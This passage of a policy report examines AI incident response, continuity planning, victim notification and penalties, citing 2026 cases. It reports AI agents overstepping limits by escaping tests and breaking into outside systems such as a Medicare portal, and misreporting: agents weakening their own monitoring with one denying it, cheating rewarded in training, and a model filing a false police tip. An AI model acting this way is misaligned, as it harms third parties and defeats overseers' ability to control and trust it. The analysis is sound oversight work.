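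Companies other than OpenAI also disclosed incidents late. CTech reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations in incidents dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported cases months after they happened.

### Evidence of voluntary care

Companies have nevertheless done much that no law clearly required. After the breach, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that agents had cheated more as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI published these findings even though they imply that the company helped cause the problem.

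In September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Researchers report such cases to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The company now publishes some cases before fixing the problem. It acknowledges that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026).

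The framework prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Researchers can learn most from these cases. But if a fifth agent broke into a fifth company in the same way as the first four, the case might not be a priority, so the framework doesn't clearly rule out another silence like the one over the wiki.

OpenAI has also accepted some expensive delays. It paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested new safeguards. In September it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These delays are better evidence of care than a published policy, because delaying a product costs money and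 helps competitors. They are weaker evidence about incident response, since many of the incidents of 2026 happened before release.

Public pressure makes the evidence harder to interpret. By late August Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to keep its documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its senior leaders had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the breach they called for strengthening SB 53. Their change of mind may be sincere, but a company's behavior under scrutiny from several attorneys general is weak evidence of how it would behave without that scrutiny.

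### Lack of will and lack of know-how

OpenAI could have avoided some of its failures with tools and information it already had. It did not use its reasoning monitors on tests that disabled some safeguards and directed models to attack computers. It restarted those tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal system. It also kept quiet about the wiki. A legal duty to monitor risky tests and report escapes would probably have changed these decisions, because managers who wanted to save time or avoid embarrassment would have had to consider the penalty.

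Other failures came from not knowing how to contain the agents, and a statute can't make a company use a containment method that nobody has invented. The agents reached the internet in July through a software flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent escapes.

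The state could, however, forbid a developer to run a test that creates a swarm of hacking agents unless the developer can show that it can contain them. This would prevent some incidents, but the developer would learn less about what its models can do before releasing them, and might discover their hacking skills only when criminals used them. Supporters of detailed duties need to decide whether they prefer that risk or the risk of an incident during testing.

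OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June don't clearly belong to either group. They noticed the message board and understood roughly what the agents were doing, and there is no sign that they wanted to hide it. But they misjudged how serious it was, and eight days later the leaders dealing with the crash didn't know what those staff had found. Written escalation rules and regular drills can help with this sort of failure. OpenAI is now adopting them voluntarily, but the law could have required it to do so before the breach.

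A later incident suggests that OpenAI has become better at detecting escapes than at stopping them. California alleges that on 20 September, another Sunday, an agent escaped during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim, and the 30-minute rule may not have applied, since it covers only the most severe alerts. If the account is accurate, a legal time limit for stopping a run might have helped.

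The monitors may become less reliable. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra had also found that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI's main improvement since July depends on reading that reasoning, so a law requiring every developer to copy that improvement might soon require something that no longer works.

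Investigators face a similar shortage of knowledge. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They also argue that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Requiring more reports would produce more evidence, but officials might struggle to compare different companies' accounts.

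Legal duties can still spread whatever know-how developers have. Anthropic's earliest reported intrusions date from April 2026. If the law had required Anthropic to tell other developers about them, OpenAI's staff might have taken their own agents' unauthorised internet access more seriously in May. But that duty would have helped only if Anthropic had already noticed the intrusions.

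## Continuity: keeping a model running and shutting it down

A fire service makes continuity plans so that it can still send out crews when its own station floods. In an emergency, an AI developer may instead have to switch off a service that hospitals and banks depend on. If Parliament copied the continuity duty from the Civil Contingencies Act without changing it, the law might punish a developer for an interruption that prevented greater harm.

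A law on continuity has to specify what should continue. The developer must keep its monitors, logs and shutdown controls working, and its customers need a way to manage without the model. If the developer goes bankrupt, someone must keep guarding the model's weights.

### Keeping the response going

Developers use their own AI for much of their work, so a fault can disable the tools they would use to investigate it. On 3 September 2026 an infrastructure problem at Anthropic disrupted its programming tool, Claude Code, as well as its chatbot, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Engineers who rely on such a tool to search their logs should have a backup that runs on a different model and different computers, and should have practised using it.

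A developer responding to an incident can lose staff as well as tools. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models barred foreign nationals from using them, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the engineer who best understood a model's safeguards were Canadian, the company would need a deputy who could lawfully take over under such an order.

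A developer also has to decide what to do when a monitor breaks but the model still works. Stopping the model is the cautious choice, and probably the right one for an agent that can move a bank's money. Stopping a homework chatbot whenever its monitor breaks would cause many outages for little benefit. An incident plan could set how long each kind of use may continue without monitoring, perhaps a minute for the agent and a day for the chatbot.

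### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The June withdrawal is a well-documented example of customers losing a model without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, on 9 June. The order came three days later and applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models kept running. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

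Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives asked the administration to lift the ban. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, the head of an Indian software company described the withdrawal as a business continuity problem, because firms had redesigned whole processes around AI.

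That is a reasonable warning, but June was a fairly mild test. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Losing a model would be much harder for a hospital that had organised its work around it for a year.

Some customers may not know which model they depend on. An adviser quoted in IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026) points out that five or six of a company's software suppliers may all use the same model. The company would think it had spread its risk, but those suppliers' products would all fail together if that model were shut down.

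In late February, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the White House labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. President Trump told every agency to stop using its technology immediately, but the White House allowed six months to end contracts with the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude ‘Operational’ After International Outage* cites reports that the military was meanwhile using Claude in its operations against Iran. The six months are a rough guide to how long a large organisation may need to replace a model it relies on.

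### A hospital, a bank and a model that must stop tonight

Suppose a developer discovers at 4 p.m. on a Friday that its newest model, when working as an agent, has been copying passwords out of customers' systems. The developer decides to withdraw the model by 8 p.m. A hospital group uses the model to sort patients' messages by urgency and draft discharge letters, and a bank uses it to review suspicious payments. The hospital group bought the service from a software supplier, so the developer doesn't know that patients are involved.

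| Who | What the plan must settle |
|---|---|
| Developer | How to cut off the dangerous uses first, which older model is safe, how much spare capacity it has, and whom to warn |
| Software supplier | Which of its products use the model, how to switch them, and who telephones the hospital |
| Hospital | Which tasks can't wait, who will do them by hand, and how to find messages that the model had only half processed |
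| Bank | Which payments to hold, and which simpler fraud checks to use meanwhile |
| Government | Which essential services depend on the model, and who gets priority if they all need the same spare capacity |

The developer should first disable the agents' access to tools, which would stop the theft of passwords. It might then let the model keep sorting messages for a few hours while the hospital calls in more nurses. This would be a poor idea if the model might deliberately mis-sort them, so the developer has to tell customers why it is withdrawing the model as well as when.

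Falling back to an older model is technically simple, because the supplier's software can send its requests to a different model. Most of the work is testing the older model beforehand. It might give a message about chest pain a lower priority than the current model does, so the hospital should check it on past messages for which doctors have agreed on the right answer. If the fault came from a training method that both models share, the older one may not be safe either.

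An older model can also fail. During the June withdrawal, Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious replacement for Fable 5, had a higher error rate than usual for about 40 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). There is no sign that displaced customers caused this, but a hospital with no other fallback would have had trouble with both models at once.

The bank could switch to another company's model if it had already signed a contract, checked the supplier's security, settled how the supplier may handle customers' data, and tested its instructions on the new model. If it had not, it would be unlikely to finish these steps by 8 p.m. on a Friday.

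Having a second supplier doesn't always prevent disruption. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at overlapping times. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported a failure at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected other companies using the centre. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. The programming tool Cursor, which uses models from several suppliers, also had problems and blamed them on the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*.

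The hospital and the bank therefore need a fallback that doesn't depend on any AI company. Nurses could sort the messages, and the bank could hold large payments and apply fixed rules to the rest. Either could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July, although it might be less capable. Staff will forget how to do the work by hand if they never practise it, and the hospital may already have cut the jobs of those who used to do it.

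Customers should also test the model again when it returns. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter that flagged more harmless programming requests and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A bank that reconnected its old system without testing it again might have got answers from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

### What financial regulators require

Finance has the most developed rules on relying on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have contracts with these suppliers that cover incident notification, business continuity, the return of data, and rights to audit the supplier and end the contract. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors issued a statement on how firms should manage the risks of frontier AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement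 places no new duties on AI companies, although their customers in finance will probably ask more of them.

The supervisors can also oversee critical suppliers directly, demanding information and carrying out inspections. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains that they decide which suppliers are critical by considering, among other things, how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how heavily firms rely on it. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

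Britain's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury designates a supplier, and the financial regulators can then make and enforce rules for the services it provides to the sector. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) says each designated company must send the regulators an annual self-assessment.

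Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. After the July announcement, the committee said that specific AI firms might need designating as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the government announced them as cloud and technology providers.

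Some of these cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's models, so a bank that buys Claude through Amazon has a supplier that regulators supervise. That supervision should make an outage at Amazon's data centres less likely, but it wouldn't have helped in June, because Amazon can't offer a model that Anthropic has withdrawn.

It is too early to say how well DORA works, because the first annual report on major technology incidents under it has no earlier figures for comparison. EU financial firms reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them started with an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Encouragingly, two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

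### Hospitals, power grids and the AI laws

PauseAI UK asked Parliament in January 2026 for something broader than the financial rules. In its evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, it argued that a power grid operator might notice an AI system behaving oddly but keep it running, because switching it off would cause an immediate blackout, while the harm from leaving it on might never happen. The bill as it then stood would let ministers order an operator to disable equipment that threatened national security, but wouldn't require the operator to be able to do so or to have a fallback.

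The group proposed an amendment requiring operators of essential services to identify the functions that must continue, and to be able to shut off the AI and run those functions at a basic level without it. Operators would also have to test these arrangements and report the results. The precedent is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers, including some in hospitals and airlines. That failure did not involve AI, but it shows how much harm can follow when many organisations depend on one product and have no fallback.

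This duty would fall on the hospital or grid operator, not the developer. That is mostly sensible, since only the hospital knows which of its tasks can't wait. But the hospital can't make a developer warn it, and may not know who the developer is.

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU requires a developer to keep a model available, give customers notice before withdrawing it, or arrange a fallback. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could do so. The list of subjects in the final law doesn't include shutdown.

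### If the developer goes bankrupt

A bankrupt developer's weights might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them. The staff who guard the weights might leave if they aren't paid. The American laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but don't specify who takes over if the company fails.

Under California's definitions, a failing developer whose revenue drops below the $500 million threshold could escape the duty to publish and follow a safety framework while still holding a dangerous model. Read literally, the law also excludes a buyer of the weights who has never trained such a model.

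Customers' contracts are unlikely to solve this, because a customer such as a bank has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a stolen model. A statute could require a developer to name a custodian for its weights and set aside enough money to guard or delete them. American nuclear operators must set aside money to dismantle their reactors for much the same reason.

### A legal duty or a better contract?

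Legislatures have good reason to leave continuity for customers mostly to contracts, because they can't set a time limit for every use. A bank, for example, can wait a day for help with a mortgage letter but not for a check on a suspicious payment. Customers who need more reliability can pay for advance notice, spare capacity or continued access to an older model.

A legal duty to keep a model running could also be dangerous. On that Friday afternoon, a manager who expected a fine for every hour offline might wait for more evidence while the agents copied more passwords. A contract that makes the developer pay compensation for every outage can create the same temptation. Whichever approach a country takes, it should make clear that a developer may stop a model in good faith for safety reasons without penalty.

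Contracts give less protection to people who aren't party to them. A patient whose urgent message goes unread gets little help from a refund to the hospital's software supplier. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that a cyberattack on one NHS supplier in June 2024 led hospitals to postpone 10,152 appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The hospitals presumably had a contract with that supplier. Small hospitals may also have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offers. No customer can find out whether a hundred others are relying on the same spare capacity.

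The law should therefore require essential services to be able to manage without the model, much as PauseAI UK proposed. Developers should have narrower duties, covering what their customers can't do for themselves. They should be able to cut off one use or group of customers without cutting off the rest, and they should keep a list of the essential services that depend on them, warn those services of a cutoff and give the reason. Software suppliers would have to tell developers which of their own customers are essential services, or the list would miss the hospital in the example.

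After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic cut off customers selectively and keep serving Americans, but it would have had to collect personal information from an enormous number of people.

A British hospital would have lost access to the model anyway, because most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law. Neither the hospital's contract nor a British statute could have made Anthropic disobey the US government, so the hospital would have had to rely on its own fallback.

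## Telling the public and those affected

Legislators have written fairly detailed rules on telling the government about AI incidents, but very few on telling anyone else. A hospital that relies on a model needs a warning before the model goes offline, so that it can switch to its fallback in time. An organisation that an AI agent has broken into also needs to be told, and it may never have dealt with the developer.

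Governments, victims and the public need different information. A government needs enough detail to investigate and to alert other developers. The owner of a hacked server needs to know which files the agent read and which passwords to change, preferably the same day. The public needs to know whether anyone is in danger and what to do about it. Later, it needs enough information to judge how the company and the officials behaved.

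### What the rules provide

California's SB 53 provides well for informing the government but poorly for informing the public and the people an incident affects. The statute's text on Counsel Stack lets officials pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but doesn't mention passing it to the victim. Even under the 24-hour rule, the developer only has to tell an authority, so any warning to the people concerned would have to come from that authority. Victims can send the state their own reports, but officials don't have to review them, as they do developers' reports.

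The public gets only the yearly anonymised summary, which must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records laws, so their residents can read a large developer's safety framework but not its incident reports. Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to tell victims or the public about incidents either.

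Under European data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. But this duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which can't warn anyone about an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

The voluntary federal practices come closest to covering everyone, since they call for developers to notify victims and, where appropriate, the public. Business Standard reported that the White House's demand of 9 October also covered notifying affected parties. That demand has no clear basis in statute.

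According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The public might therefore hear about a serious incident, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems, months later than a minor one, such as an agent hiding a mistake from its user.

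### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

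The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. The portal held statistics rather than patients' records. Services Australia's systems didn't detect the intrusion.

OpenAI found the breach while searching old records after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and reached the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security co-ordinator didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

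On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case didn't appear to be among them. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the case on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

OpenAI's first notice also turned out to be wrong about credentials. The email said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but its later account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately, Services Australia might have left those credentials in use for more than two weeks.

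Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited in order to understand more of the facts. He said the company had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

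### The false murder tip

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model falsely wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the company was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

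The model left the name and contact fields blank. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police say staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up, which would have been a second safeguard.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and ended the test. The police say the company notified them on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) says it did so on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company and the police met on 8 October, which may explain the difference.

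Anthropic told the police that it would publish a report on Friday 9 October. The police announced the incident that day, before the report came out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes them as doing so "in the interests of full government transparency and accountability".

### Slow to notice, slow to tell

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
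|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company knows | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Victim hears | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public hears | 24 September | 9 October |
| Days to notice | Up to 54 | 72 |
| Days from noticing to telling the victim | At least 29 | 9 |

(The 84 days that Albanese complained of runs from the American date of the breach, 18 June.)

A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have worked fairly well in Australia. With a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The same limit would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by only six days.

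Slow detection needs a different remedy. A law could require developers to search the records of every test with internet access within, say, a week, and to set up an alert for whenever an agent submits a form or runs commands on an outsider's computer. It may be simpler to keep tests off the live internet. ITmedia reports that Anthropic decided in October to cut off internet access for all its internal tests until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

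Searching records can be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. A notice deadline that starts at discovery gives companies another reason not to search, because they owe no notice of incidents they haven't found. The deadline should therefore come with a duty to search.

Anthropic's April intrusions followed the same pattern as the Philadelphia case. Anthropic acted quickly once it began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopping all its cyber evaluations that day and publishing its findings a week later, but it could have started the review much sooner.

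Some of the delay in Australia was the government's fault. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that her staff could manage it better. No duty on developers will help much if the warning sits among hoaxes until the daily check. A government could staff a contact point at all hours to take the developer's call and find the right person at the affected agency. Private companies could at least publish the address of someone who can deal with an intrusion.

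### What openness achieves

The case for telling victims is hard to dispute. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government server that anyone else could have exploited without a password. Services Australia, the only body that could fix it, didn't know about it.

Supporters of a duty to inform the general public often argue that people can then protect themselves. That argument is weak in both of these cases. If Albanese had announced the breach in August, Medicare patients would not have needed to do anything, because the portal didn't hold their records. The argument would be much stronger if an agent had copied people's bank details or somebody had used a model to contaminate a water supply.

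Publicity is probably more useful for checking what companies and officials claim. Australians know about the 2.42 a.m. email and the unread inbox because a senator asked for the documents. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. A company also has a reason to act faster if it knows that the dates of an incident and its response will become public.

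A public notice can also reach victims the developer has missed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it can contact only those its own search finds. If a health department in another country read that an agent had run commands through a statistics portal, its staff could check their own logs for the same thing.

### Reasons to wait

Early publicity can help attackers. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers the cataloguing of software flaws, asks people who report a flaw to keep it secret while the company works on a fix. This is normal and sensible in computer security. It would have been reckless to publish the command that opened the Medicare portal before Services Australia had fixed the flaw.

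A developer can usually disclose an incident while keeping the details of the flaw secret. It could state that an agent had entered a government system and read internal files, without explaining how the agent got in or even naming the system. The case for secrecy also weakens if the owner of the software does nothing about the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, on flaws in other people's software, allows the company to go public if the owner can't be reached or is unlikely to act, or if there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw.

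False alarm is a harder problem. Many people who hear that an AI has hacked Medicare will worry about their own medical records, and a correction may not reach them. Australians were already wary of AI, with 44% seeing it as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity in an August survey, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Frequent warnings can also teach people to ignore them. Few people would have kept reading if each of OpenAI's notices to 100 organisations had set off an alert on everyone's phone.

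The law could separate public records of incidents from public warnings. Most incidents would get a short entry on a website, which mainly journalists and security staff would read. Officials would broadcast a warning only if people needed to do something.

Some victims don't want publicity. Anthropic left the outside organisations' names out of its October report, partly because some of them asked it to. A small company could lose customers over an intrusion it did nothing to cause, and it may be less willing to help the developer investigate if it expects to be named in the news. The public usually doesn't need the victim's name, but it has a stronger claim to know when the victim is a government body or when the agent took information about other people.

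The most serious objection to a disclosure duty is that it may let the developer control how an incident is described. Anthropic wrote that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for a tip in a spam folder and some unprocessed visa forms, but the company was judging its own conduct. Early accounts are also often wrong, as OpenAI's were about the credentials in Australia and about why its agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that has to publish within days may commit to an explanation and then be reluctant to drop it.

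A rule could reduce this risk by limiting the first notice to a few facts: what the agent did, whether it has stopped, what the company doesn't yet know, and when the next update will come. Explanations could wait for the investigation. The company should also have to correct a notice as soon as it learns that any part is wrong, which would have helped Services Australia.

### Who should speak

In Britain, councils and other Category 1 responders must be ready to warn and advise the public when an emergency is likely or has occurred. The 2005 Regulations require them to consider the importance of not alarming people unnecessarily, and to agree which of them will take the lead so that the public doesn't get conflicting messages.

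This duty wouldn't have applied to the Medicare breach or the false tip if they had happened in Britain, because neither was close to an emergency. It would matter if an agent disabled the computers that send out ambulances. People would need to know which number to call, and the ambulance service could tell them but OpenAI couldn't. American nuclear operators likewise leave the authorities to warn people living nearby.

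The developer is the victim's best source of information because it has the logs and can answer questions about them. It should contact the victim directly and send a copy to the government in case the victim doesn't read the email. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly. A law could require every developer to do the same.

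Victims can usually explain an incident to their own customers or citizens better than a developer can, as the Philadelphia police did. But they also have reputations to protect. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's systems missed the breach. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

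A regulator is therefore the best choice to keep the public record, although the developer and the victim should remain free to give their own accounts. Each entry could be a few lines long and give the dates when the incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the victim heard about it. Companies may resist publishing even this much for fear of lawsuits, but without those dates nobody outside the company could tell whether it was slow to notice an incident or slow to admit it. California's summaries don't have to include them.

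## Penalties, lawsuits, audits and protection for candid reporting

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report a critical safety incident. The same maximum applies if the developer never publishes a safety framework or ignores the one it published, according to the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The fine is small for companies of this size. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents, so a company that skipped such a search would save more than the maximum fine in two days.

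A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, but the section sets no fine for failing to do so. The Attorney General would have to use another law.

### How much the fines would hurt

The table sets the maximum fines beside the revenue of an invented developer that earns $20 billion a year.

| | Maximum fine | Share of the developer's revenue | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
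| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | Attorney General |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | Attorney General |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | Attorney General |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million | European Commission |

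The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers intentional and negligent breaches by providers of general-purpose models. It is the only one of these maximums that rises with the company's revenue. The invented developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold for a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

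The American maximum penalties used to be higher. California's was $10 million before amendments reduced it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. New York's was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Restoring the old figures would have limited effect, since even $30 million is 0.15% of the hypothetical developer's revenue.

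Victims can't make up for the low fines by suing, because California and Illinois give them no right to sue under these laws, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that New York doesn't either.

A company can also hide many incidents without breaking a reporting duty, because the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. It might still break the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not by staying silent. Illinois also excuses false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the National Law Review.

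### What staff and auditors can reveal

A state can punish a company for hiding an incident only if someone reports the incident or the state discovers it. Often only the company's staff know about it.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They can sue the company themselves and ask a court for a quick order to protect them. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns, and anyone who uses it should get monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency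 Regulation* (2025).

If agents started leaving notes for one another in a company's software store, SB 53 would probably protect an on-call safety engineer who reported them. It probably wouldn't protect a programmer on another team who happened to see the notes, or a contractor hired to attack the model's safeguards. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but it may not help if the incident broke no law.

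Illinois also bans retaliation and requires large developers to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees.

Independent auditors can find problems that nobody has complained about. A company's own report contains only what the company noticed and chose to include, whereas an auditor can start from the raw records. The auditor might pick 50 alarms at random from the past three months and trace who read each one, what they decided, and whether the company should have reported it. The auditor might also list every test that could reach the internet and check which ones had a working monitor. At OpenAI, this check might have revealed that the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face had no reasoning monitors.

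IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that regulator-approved auditors could help detect misreporting, with legal sanctions for companies that misreport negligently or deliberately. Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a company kept its own promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes going further, with minimum federal standards for safety frameworks and independent reviewers to check compliance.

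An auditor who visits once a year may not know where to look. It would help if staff could speak to the auditor without their managers in the room.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

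The title page cites two older laws and doesn't mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that harms a community, such as a factory polluting a neighbourhood.

This choice matters because state officials had already said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state might have argued that OpenAI had broken its published framework, but SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The older laws let a judge order a company to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants an order forcing OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 doesn't prescribe either, so a judge could impose detailed requirements on OpenAI that legislators chose to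 leave out of SB 53.

For the claim about misleading statements, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments, records of a weekend when nobody was monitoring them would be strong evidence. OpenAI might reply that its statements described its general practice or were true of most tests.

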